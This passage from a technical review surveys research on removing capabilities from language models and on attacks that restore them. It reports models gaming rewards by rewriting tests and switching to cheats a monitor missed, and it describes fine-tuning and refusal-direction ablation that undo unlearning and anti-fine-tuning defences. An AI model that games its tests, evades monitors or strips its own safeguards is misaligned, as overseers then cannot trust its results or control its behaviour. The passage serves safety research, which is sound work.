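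recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies measured on the untrained facts. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as the unlearning had left other abilities largely intact.

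That ratio slightly overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract guessing. On four-option questions, if the original model scores 65 per cent and the unlearned one recovers to 57, the ratio is 88 per cent, but the model has regained only 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 80 per cent. That is still a large recovery on facts that the training never mentioned.

In the same year, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki and colleagues, gave even stronger evidence against removal. According to Proud and Fram's summary, fine-tuning on unrelated data restored benchmark accuracy after RMU, and so did removing a single direction. Unrelated data can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have survived.

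Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks.

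### Eight Perl programs

Proud and Fram's Perl edits show that a model can recover a removed skill with very little training. All five models with a clean single-layer edit regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples. For a model that barely met the removal target, regaining half means going from solving about 41 per cent of the problems to about 68 per cent.

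Eight programs contain only a small part of a programming language, which suggests that most of the recovered skill was still in the weights. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because skills don't divide into independent facts. Practice on some Perl problems can teach a model to solve others, especially if it still knows Python and Bash. Giving the same eight examples to a model that had never seen Perl would show how much the examples themselves teach. The distinction hardly matters for the security of a release, because an attacker needed only eight examples whether they uncovered the skill or taught it again.

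### Defences that expect the attack

Some developers train a model to withstand later fine-tuning. Most of this work protects refusals, so the attacker is trying to make the model answer harmful requests rather than restore a skill it lacks. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen such defences and tested six of them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept training each defended model on harmful examples and, at intervals, scored the usefulness of its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

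All 72 of these runs produced a more harmful model than the one the developer would have released, by 0.37 on average. In the most aggressive of the three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence protects against only a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or a small change to the weights, and that continued training goes beyond that limit.

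One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 in every run, but the defended model was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.43 on a set of general tests where the undefended model scored 0.66. VAA failed on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness rose to 0.24, but general capability also fell from 0.46 to 0.26, which might still frustrate an attacker. A fine-tuning test therefore has to track general ability throughout the attack and continue well past the amount of training the defence was designed to resist. Each run used only one random seed, so small differences between defences mean little.

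A defence against fine-tuning may also fail against an attack that involves no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two prominent defences, TAR and SEAM, on Llama-3.1-8B by removing a refusal direction from the model's weights. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On one set of harmful requests, removing the direction raised the share that the model answered from 2 to 73 per cent with SEAM, from 5 to 26 per cent with TAR, and from 13 to 85 per cent with neither defence.

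Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many versions of the attack worked on it. When they used only the version that had worked best on separate requests, SEAM answered 58 per cent of requests and TAR answered 6 per cent, so most of the attack's success against TAR came from repeated attempts. Anyone with the weights can make unlimited attempts. The researchers also trained models to withstand this kind of ablation, which lowered the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20 per cent.

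Proud and Fram found the reverse problem. Their models that kept refusing under ablation stopped refusing after the smallest amount of fine-tuning they measured, just as the ordinary refusal-trained models did. A tester who has tried only one class of attack therefore can't infer much about another. All of these defences make the model refuse to use an ability it still has, so an attacker only needs to remove the refusal.

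### Layered Unlearning

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to make knowledge harder to recover without removing it. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses everything on the forbidden list. The constant c plays this role in the toy example. Training on any part of the list would weaken the inhibitor and expose the rest, so they try to create several inhibitors, each covering a different part of the list.

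With the list divided into parts A, B and C, the method has three stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C. If that inhibitor survives the later stages, an attacker who trains on C will disable only the inhibitor from stage three, and A and B will stay suppressed. But an attacker who trains on A works against all three inhibitors at once.

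Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP. They retrained the model on one part of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other parts, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The averages below come from their results for single parts.

| Attacker trains on | Tested on | RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later part, as questions | Earlier parts | 41% | 30% |
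| An earlier part, as questions | Later parts | 44% | 47% |
| A later part, as raw text | Earlier parts | 47% | 41% |
| An earlier part, as raw text | Later parts | 47% | 52% |

The layers block most of the recovery in one direction if the attacker trains on multiple-choice questions. In the other direction, the layered model does slightly worse than the ordinary one. Training on raw text about the subject also gets around much of the protection, and raw text is what an attacker is most likely to have. The protection was more consistent when Qian and colleagues applied the layers to SimNPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the target answers. Accuracy after retraining on one part averaged 42 per cent instead of about 51, whether the attacker used questions or raw text, and the order of the parts mattered much less.

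The method also requires a separate, carefully tuned round of unlearning for each part. The model has to distinguish every pair of parts, so the difficulty grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. It is unclear how a developer would divide a skill. Facts about different viruses can go into separate lists, but almost any working Perl program uses variables, loops and strings, so examples from one part would help an attacker recover the others. The developer could put the examples an attacker is least likely to have in the first part, but for a skill like programming, such examples may not exist.

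### Edits that disappear when the weights are rounded

Some edits don't need an attacker to undo them, because converting the weights to bf16 for release can erase small changes. If the original weight w is already a bf16 number, rounding to the nearest value cancels a small change Δw that increases its size whenever

|Δw| < 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8)

For a weight of about 0.0123, the limit is 0.00003, or 0.25% of the weight. Gentle unlearning changes many weights by less than this. In two of Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, the drop in the probability of correct programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the model they had been training. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) describes a similar effect in models whose weights take only three values, where the conversion can undo most of the changes from gentle training.

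Rounding can hide a successful attack too. Proud and Fram retrained a model from which they had removed Perl and evaluated it at 32 and 16 bits. In their gentlest attack, rounding to 16 bits removed 82 per cent of the recovered skill (95 per cent interval 51 to 107, where a figure above 100 means the model ended up worse than before the attack). In stronger attacks, rounding removed almost none of it. An attacker can also keep the retrained weights at 32 bits, so rounding offers no protection. But a tester who runs only gentle attacks and scores them at 16 bits could wrongly conclude that the edit is durable.

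The number of weights that rounding resets doesn't show how much a model's behaviour will change, so the model still has to be tested. In eight other models that Proud and Fram had fine-tuned to stop refusing, the conversion reset 37 to 41 per cent of the changed weights, but the number of harmful requests each model answered, out of 200, changed by no more than eight. Their comparisons changed both the stored weights and the arithmetic used to run the models, so they don't measure the effect of storage alone.

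Many people who run open models compress them further, to 4 bits per weight. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that this can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the smallest gap between 4-bit values is about 0.00084 for the relevant weights. The changes made by existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller, so rounding can erase them.

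They trace this to the limit on collateral damage. If unlearning may raise the loss on retained text by at most ε, and it spreads the change over n weights, the typical change per weight can be at most about

√(2ε / (nF))

where F is the average sensitivity of the retained loss to a weight. With all 8 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F around 1, this gives 0.0000022, roughly 380 times too small to survive rounding. Editing fewer weights allows a larger change in each, but the gain grows only with the square root. Restricting the edit to 3.2 per cent of the weights, as Sadhu and colleagues did, raises the limit by a factor of less than 6. To reach the 4-bit step by concentration alone, they would have had to confine the edit to fewer than 0.001 per cent of the weights.

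Their solution is to choose the components that matter most for the forbidden answers, train only those, and then enlarge any change smaller than the rounding step. After 4-bit rounding, the edited model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell by another 4 points instead of recovering, and its general-knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original. Rounding is a much weaker test than fine-tuning, because it changes weights without regard to the forbidden skill, while fine-tuning changes them in whatever direction restores it.

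### Whether knowing the location makes removal last

If fine-tuning works by restoring access to stored knowledge, a developer might do better to edit where the model stores that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, partly because they have measured different things.

The best evidence that it does comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which tested facts about which sport an athlete plays, like the question about Miroslav Milutinović. A model seems to answer such questions in two stages. Layers of neurons first look up the athlete and add information about the sport to the residual stream, and later components then extract that information and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport they associated with selected athletes. They confined the edit either to the lookup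 layers or to components that an automatic method had chosen for their effect on the output.

They then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20 per cent of the original knowledge came back when the edit was in the lookup layers, compared with up to 63 per cent when the edited components were chosen by their effect on the output. Probes helped explain the difference by showing that the early layers still represented the correct sport almost perfectly after the output-based edits, so those edits had mostly changed how stored knowledge reached the model's output.

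Only one of the paper's tasks gave a usable retraining test. When the researchers changed every player of one sport, retraining the model on half of the players naturally taught it about the rest. When they edited a broader collection of facts, hardly anything came back, whichever components they had edited. The sports-facts result also raises a concern about switches for tool calling. An edit at the start of the reply suppresses calls well because the routes to a call have joined by then, but it leaves everything before that point intact. By analogy, fine-tuning would probably undo it easily.

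Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, they chose the location themselves. They picked a random 10 per cent of the vectors that the neurons write to the residual stream, and trained a set of invented facts into those vectors alone. They then unlearned the facts by editing either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods and two models, editing the correct vectors gave no significantly better balance between forgetting and retaining. In a further experiment, changing the wrong vectors was about as effective as changing the right ones at reproducing the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the facts.

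This shows that a developer can suppress knowledge from many places in a model, which fits the evidence that unlearning blocks access. But Lee and colleagues measured what the models forgot and kept without retraining them. When they edited the wrong vectors, the vectors holding the facts stayed unchanged, so an attacker might have recovered the facts quite easily. Their result and Guo and colleagues' could therefore both be right.

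Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined a retraining test with knowledge stored in a known location. They trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then applied three existing unlearning methods and one that knew which weights held the details. They scored each weight by how the method had changed it, and measured the method's precision as the probability that a random weight storing the details ranked above a random other weight. A method that did not target the storage weights would score 0.5. For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, and the method that knew the location scored 0.915.

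After retraining on other people's details, the model edited with the informed method leaked the fewest e-mail addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, the informed method did no better than SimNPO, which had changed weights with little regard to where the details were stored. The two methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference in leaked e-mail addresses. Researchers could separate the effects of location and objective by repeating Lee and colleagues' comparison, which used the same objective at the right and wrong locations, and then retraining both models.

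Both studies inserted their facts through additional training. Deeb and Roger found signs that information learned this way is easier to remove durably than information from pretraining, so a clear result might not carry over to a skill learned in pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues note that an ordinary model may not store a memory in any one small area.

Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding the location in ordinary models, and none clearly beat an edit that didn't use a location. The two methods that split the weights into components removed too little to be worth attacking. For one of these, Proud and Fram also lacked a working attack, because theirs had restored less than half of what ordinary RMU removed. If it had failed against the new edit, that wouldn't have shown that the edit was harder to undo.

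In a third test, on a model with 67 million parameters, they reset the input vectors for 140 names, which lowered recall of the associated facts to 0.06. Copying the vectors from a similar model brought recall back to between 0.77 and 0.82. But the copied vectors carried facts themselves, since they also raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a model whose training data omitted those names. The test therefore couldn't show how much knowledge remained in the deeper layers. Larger models also rarely have a separate token for each name. In Qwen3, only 1 of the 307 tokens they checked was suitable.

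The fourth method, PISCES, looked the most promising. It finds features associated with a concept and edits the weights that write them. Proud and Fram used it to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2B, and their attacks did not restore that knowledge past the threshold they had set for recovery. The same attacks did restore the knowledge in most of the models they had edited to a similar degree with RMU. On that evidence alone, the removal would seem to have lasted because PISCES found the features first.

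But when Proud and Fram made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted recovery, even though the edit had removed less to begin with. The resistance may therefore come from the way PISCES changes the weights, whichever features it targets. To check whether the edit makes a model worse at learning anything, Proud and Fram taught the edited models new invented facts. The edited models passed 5 of 8 tests, compared with 6 of 8 for the original. That rules out a general failure to learn, though eight tests are too few to exclude a milder impairment. The random controls were incomplete and didn't all match the PISCES edits in how much damage they did, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding the right features contributed to the durability.

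## Training removable modules instead of finding features afterwards

Developers who can't find where ordinary training puts a capability can instead choose its location before training begins. They reserve some parameters for the capability, train those parameters on the relevant examples, and disable them in deployments that shouldn't have it. This is still ablation, but developers don't have to search for the parameters to disable.

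Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the training technique behind most of this work. Normally, a training example adjusts every parameter that could have reduced the model's error on it. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on what the example contains. Let a be the activity of one part of the network, and let the mask m be 1 for examples that may train that part and 0 for the rest. The network then computes

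x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient backwards. Since x equals a in both cases, the mask doesn't change the model's output on the example, only which parameters learn from it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had done this only for "California". Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it also picks up related material that nobody labelled, which the researchers call absorption. This is useful because nobody can label a whole training set perfectly, but it also means that the developer doesn't fully control what ends up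 in the removable part.

### How GRAM assigns data to modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues propose for access control, does this for several capabilities at once. In each transformer layer, GRAM keeps a large core block of neurons, adds a small module for each restricted capability, and sums their outputs:

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core block, which is always on. The other Eᵢ are the modules, which the developer turns on or off by setting mᵢ to 1 or 0. In the study's main model, the core block has 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules has 640. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules are active and which parameters are updated. "Core" in the table below includes the attention layers and everything else the capabilities share.

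| Training batch | Probability | Active | Learns from the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 − p_cr | Core | Core |
| General text | p_cr | Core and one random module | Both |
| Restricted subject i | p_as | Core and module i | Both |
| Restricted subject i | 1 − p_as | Core and module i | Module i only |

The provider turns on the modules a customer is permitted to use and ablates the rest. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles from one training run. A developer who releases the weights can leave the restricted modules out of the file.

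### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well each model predicts text, but a raw difference in loss is hard to compare between subjects. They therefore convert it to a compute ratio. They track the baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and fit a curve to its loss on each subject after s training steps:

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss. The compute ratio is

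CR = L⁻¹(loss of the model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1 (these numbers are invented), and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology papers is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) = 3.98. If a model with its virology module ablated has a loss of 4.27 on the same papers, the baseline reached that loss at step (10/4.27)¹⁰, or about 5,000. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.5, although the loss is only 7 per cent higher.

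Even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above zero, because general text teaches it grammar, scientific vocabulary and some biology. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that ablation removed half of the model's virology knowledge. It is more useful to compare GRAM's ratio with that of a separate model trained without the restricted text, an approach called data filtering. If the two ratios match, ablating the module has removed about as much as never training on the subject would have.

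Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in small models trained on children's stories, with some story topics as the restricted subjects. Raising p_as from 0 to 1, which lets restricted stories train the core more often, raised the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on permitted topics. It also raised the ratio on ablated topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so better performance came with weaker removal.

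When p_cr is 0, no general text passes through the modules during training, and turning one on lowered the ratio on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. When p_cr is 1, general text always passes through some module, so the core comes to depend on a module being active, and ablating all of them lowered the ratio to 0.79. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values, with p_as between 0.3 and 0.5 and p_cr between 0.2 and 0.5.

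### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They included general scientific papers in the core data, in the same format as the restricted papers, so that a module could not score well just by learning that format.

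GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five profiles, while GRAM needed one run, which used the same computing budget as the baseline. With the virology module on, the model reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Turning the module up gradually from 0 to 1 steadily restored performance on virology and left general performance almost unchanged. In example sentences, ablating a module made specialist words such as "fission" and "scission" harder to predict but had almost no effect on ordinary words.

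Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on forbidden text. They then fine-tuned every model on 512 sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes, and recorded each model's best result. The fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning. GRAM resisted it about as well as the filtered models did.

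The children's-story experiment, with 26-million-parameter models and a smaller attack of 128 sequences, showed the same pattern:

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Detachable adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

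The filtered model provides a control, which the Perl experiments lacked. It had no training on the removed topics before fine-tuning, so its gain of 0.09 shows how much a model learns from the fine-tuning examples alone. GRAM also gained 0.09, so there is no sign that fine-tuning uncovered hidden knowledge. MaxEnt gained 0.14 and ended almost level with the baseline.

GRAM probably works better than editing afterwards because removing a module doesn't take away anything the rest of the network learned to rely on. The core trains on general text with the modules off much of the time, and when it processes restricted text, the module is on to handle the specialised part. However, in the 800-million-parameter model, p_as was 0.5, so about half of the restricted batches also trained the core. Experiments found that the capability still ended up mostly in the module, but the design doesn't guarantee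 this for other capabilities.

### Larger models and a fixed attack

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion and keeping only the virology module on. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. With both methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed close to the baseline. They attribute the fall to larger models learning more of the specialist content in a paper, whereas small models mostly learn general language that they could have learned elsewhere.

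Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size, while the amount of restricted training text grew. Restricted text made up 1 per cent of the core data, divided among four subjects, so the smallest model had about 2.4 million tokens per subject and the largest about 250 million. The attack text was therefore equal to more than a fifth of the smallest model's text on a subject, but about 0.2 per cent of the largest model's. An attacker with a large model would probably look for more text. The results show that a fixed amount of text recovers less in a larger model, but they provide little evidence of what an attacker with more text could recover.

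The researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. The largest GRAM model also performed better on virology than the trend predicts, because they had changed how they combined gradients from different batches without reducing the extra weight they gave to restricted text. In a test at 200 million parameters, the change in combining gradients raised GRAM's ratio on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal almost unchanged at 0.69. The change therefore helps GRAM, but the figures at different sizes aren't strictly comparable.

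### When labels are missing

All these results assume that every document is labelled correctly. Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels removed. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model trains on it. GRAM activates and trains the core and all the modules on every unlabelled batch. With all the modules ablated, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects, where lower means better removal, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

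Absorption is the likely explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted updates only those reserved parameters. Text confidently labelled as safe passes through the network with them switched off, and uncertain text trains the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. In earlier work, Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations of chosen layers, which also changes what earlier layers learn. Shilov and colleagues instead let gradients flow normally, then discard the unwanted weight updates.

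They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, 144 million tokens of it reached the model without any masking. The model's remaining Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leak was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering would have leaked 100 per cent by this measure, because an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient measurements showed that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, as absorption predicts.

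Both experiments removed labels at random, or nearly so. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a dangerous method described in unusual language, and a module trained on the obvious cases might not absorb those. Shilov and colleagues tested a case closer to this problem, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They removed biology using Wikipedia's topic labels, which put each article under one heading, so articles about medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. Their method removed more biology than a filter that deleted only biology articles, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than a filter that also deleted articles on those subjects.

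They then fine-tuned the edited models on biology until each matched an unfiltered one:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was therefore about seven times as durable as RMU and roughly equal to filtering. Some of that durability may reflect a slightly weaker model, which relearns more slowly, because masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6 per cent. Shilov and colleagues also compared masking with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, masking's advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages.

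### Filtering and detachable adapters

Data filtering is the best-tested way to make a removal last. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version sent some of these documents to a small classifier for a second check. Neither filter caused a detectable loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, nearly 600 times as much text as in the GRAM attack.

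The models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activity on forbidden text, helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness, and GRAM has no obvious protection against it either. This is a particular problem for agents. If a provider ablates the Lisp module but leaves web search on, the model can still read a Lisp manual, and a capable model that knows other languages may need little else to write Lisp.

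A developer can also combine filtering with low-rank adapters, which are small trained corrections to the weights like the ones Fu and colleagues used. The developer trains a base model without the restricted text, freezes it, and trains an adapter for each restricted subject. Removing the adapters restores the base model exactly. If the labels are complete, the base model was trained on no restricted text, so this method is as durable as filtering. GRAM does not guarantee this, because some restricted text trains its core.

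Roland and colleagues found that, in a model with 800 million parameters, detachable adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one subject was permitted. But with all four adapters on, the model got worse at every subject. GRAM's modules worked together even though they had never all been active at once during training. Adapters also did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing, because the base model had already learned from the unlabelled text. At 100 million parameters, swapping the two kinds of module made little difference, so GRAM's advantage comes from how it is trained rather than the shape of its modules.

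A provider can also attach an adapter to block a capability. *Locket* (2025) describes adapters that make a model refuse requests for features a customer hasn't paid for. This suits a hosted service but not released weights, because a recipient can leave the adapter off.

### A module for tool use

The GRAM experiments cover three bodies of knowledge and one programming language, Lisp. Lisp is closest to an agentic capability, but Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts Lisp code and didn't run any programs it wrote. Proud and Fram's Perl runs showed that how well a model predicts code is an unreliable guide to whether the code it writes works. Roland and colleagues also stopped after pretraining. They say instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could strengthen or erode the separation, and models learn most of their tool use in those stages.

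Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, did build a separate module for tool use. They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained additional blocks of neurons for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and combined them with a small router that weights the blocks for each token. They wanted to make models cheaper to update, but the results also show what each block contributes:

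| Blocks added to the original model | Code score | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics, code | 48.1 | 19.9 |
| Mathematics, code, tool use | 48.3 | 45.8 |

Without the tool-use block, the score is near the bottom of the scale. A failed merge that could do almost nothing else still scored 19.7 on the same test. Coding ability is less cleanly separated. The original model scored 11.8 on code, and adding only the mathematics block raised this to 20.2, so leaving out the code block wouldn't remove everything the model had learned about programming.

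This is encouraging for a removable tool-use module, but the low score came from a model the researchers assembled without the block. They didn't ablate the block from the finished model or try to recover tool use by fine-tuning. The block also couldn't hold the whole capability. When Morrison and colleagues trained it with the rest of the network frozen, it scored only 20.3, compared with 46.4 when they also let training change the token vectors and the output layer. The model needed to learn new special tokens for tool calls, which belong to the shared parts of the network. For mathematics, reinforcement learning worked only when the shared attention layers could change too.

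A developer could remove the vectors for the new tokens along with the module, but the model could still write tool calls in plain text. A low score on a test of formal tool calls therefore doesn't show how much of the ability to choose a tool and write its arguments remains in the shared layers.

The decision to call a tool may fit into a small module. *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026) examined how agent training had changed the weights of two models, and which changes affected tool calls. In each layer, 64 directions, under 2 per cent of the total, accounted for 88 per cent of the squared gradient of the tool-call loss in one model and 97 per cent in the other. That loss covers opening a call and naming a tool, so choosing sensible arguments and using the results could depend on much more of the network.

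Adapters can hold a working skill that the base model lacks. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, Ge (2026) invented a language called Fauxthon by swapping Python's keywords and symbols, and trained an adapter for it on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base model passed none of 500 program tests, while the model with the adapter passed 290. With a second adapter, trained on an invented data format, the model also passed none, so each skill existed only with its own adapter. The separation is so clean partly because nobody had written Fauxthon before, whereas a model trained on the web has seen a great deal of Perl and many descriptions of tools.

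Turning the adapter on also lowered the model's score on a standard Python test to 7.3 per cent, presumably because the new keywords interfered with the old ones. Ge avoided this problem by letting the agent switch adapters while it worked. That is a sensible way to use specialised skills, but for access control the provider would have to decide which adapters are on.

### Routing during reinforcement learning

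In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own rewarded attempts at a task, so a routing method has to label behaviour as it appears. Cloud and colleagues tried this in a grid world, where a small network learned to visit two kinds of square. They could steer the network towards one kind by ablating the module for the other, even with labels on as little as 1 per cent of the data.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking in language models, in which a model earns a reward by cheating. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught only one of three kinds of cheating. They added two adapters to every layer. Attempts that the monitor flagged trained only the "forget" adapter,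 and all others trained both. They also trained the model on separate programming problems with the forget adapter off, so that the model would work well without that adapter.

During training, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts. With the forget adapter ablated, it cheated in 1.6 per cent, down from 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. It also solved 79 per cent of the puzzles honestly, up from 60 per cent. Routing was essential to this result, because when both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after one was ablated. Penalising the cheating that the monitor caught did no better, because the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed.

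Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded sessions of agents coding over many turns in a command line. Agents cheated in half of the sessions, and only a fifth of those had a label. After ablation, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to cheat. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent of the tasks, as did the original model before fine-tuning.

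These experiments come closest to a removable module for agentic behaviour, but what they changed was the model's propensity to cheat. A model that had never seen the cheating sessions could already cheat when asked, so ablating the forget adapter can't have left the network without that ability. Ablation made the model much less inclined to cheat, which is how Ward and colleagues describe the result. Routing tool calls in the same way might produce a model that almost never calls a tool but could quickly learn to do so again. The test with the larger model also used only one training run per method, and a prompt is a weaker form of elicitation than fine-tuning.

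Useful task skills can also end up in the adapter that the developer later ablates, because attempts without a flag train both adapters. When Ward and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on differently formatted programming problems, ablating that adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points in four of five formats.

### What the labels would have to cover

Tool use should be much easier to label than cheating or dangerous biology, because a parser can find every formal call in a training example. Deciding how much of the example to route to the module is harder. Suppose an agent spends twenty turns fixing a program, during which it plans the repair, calls tools, reads error messages and revises its plan. If the developer routes only the tokens of the calls, the module will mostly learn when to open a call and how to write one. The planning stays in the core, where a customer with a custom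 harness can use it. Routing the whole session puts planning and debugging in the module as well, so customers without tool access get a worse model for ordinary programming.

Even a model that has never trained on tool calls may have most of what it needs to make them. Shportko and colleagues found that their base model could name suitable tools before any tool training. *Tool-R0* (2026) used reinforcement learning in which a model invents tool-calling tasks and practises on them, without any existing dataset. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 23 points to 47.8. An attacker who lacks examples of tool use may therefore be able to do without them, although the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn tool calls from nothing, because Qwen's earlier instruction tuning may have included some.

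As of December 2026, no published study appears to have routed tool use into a removable module, ablated the module, and then tried to restore tool use by fine-tuning. A convincing experiment would need three models with the same pretraining: one with the module ablated, one that never trained on tool use, and one with full tool training. Fine-tuning the first two on the same examples would show whether the ablated model learns tool use faster. If it doesn't, ablation has removed everything that tool training added, though not the planning and language skills that make tool use easy to learn.

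Persuasion would be harder still, because persuasive techniques appear in almost every ordinary reply and a developer would have to decide which text to route. Routing it all would put most of the model's conversational training into the module. If the developer routed only obvious examples, such as sales scripts and campaign speeches, the core would still learn to argue from the remaining text, and absorption might also pull some ordinary explanation into the module.

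## Designing an adversarial test and setting the pass mark

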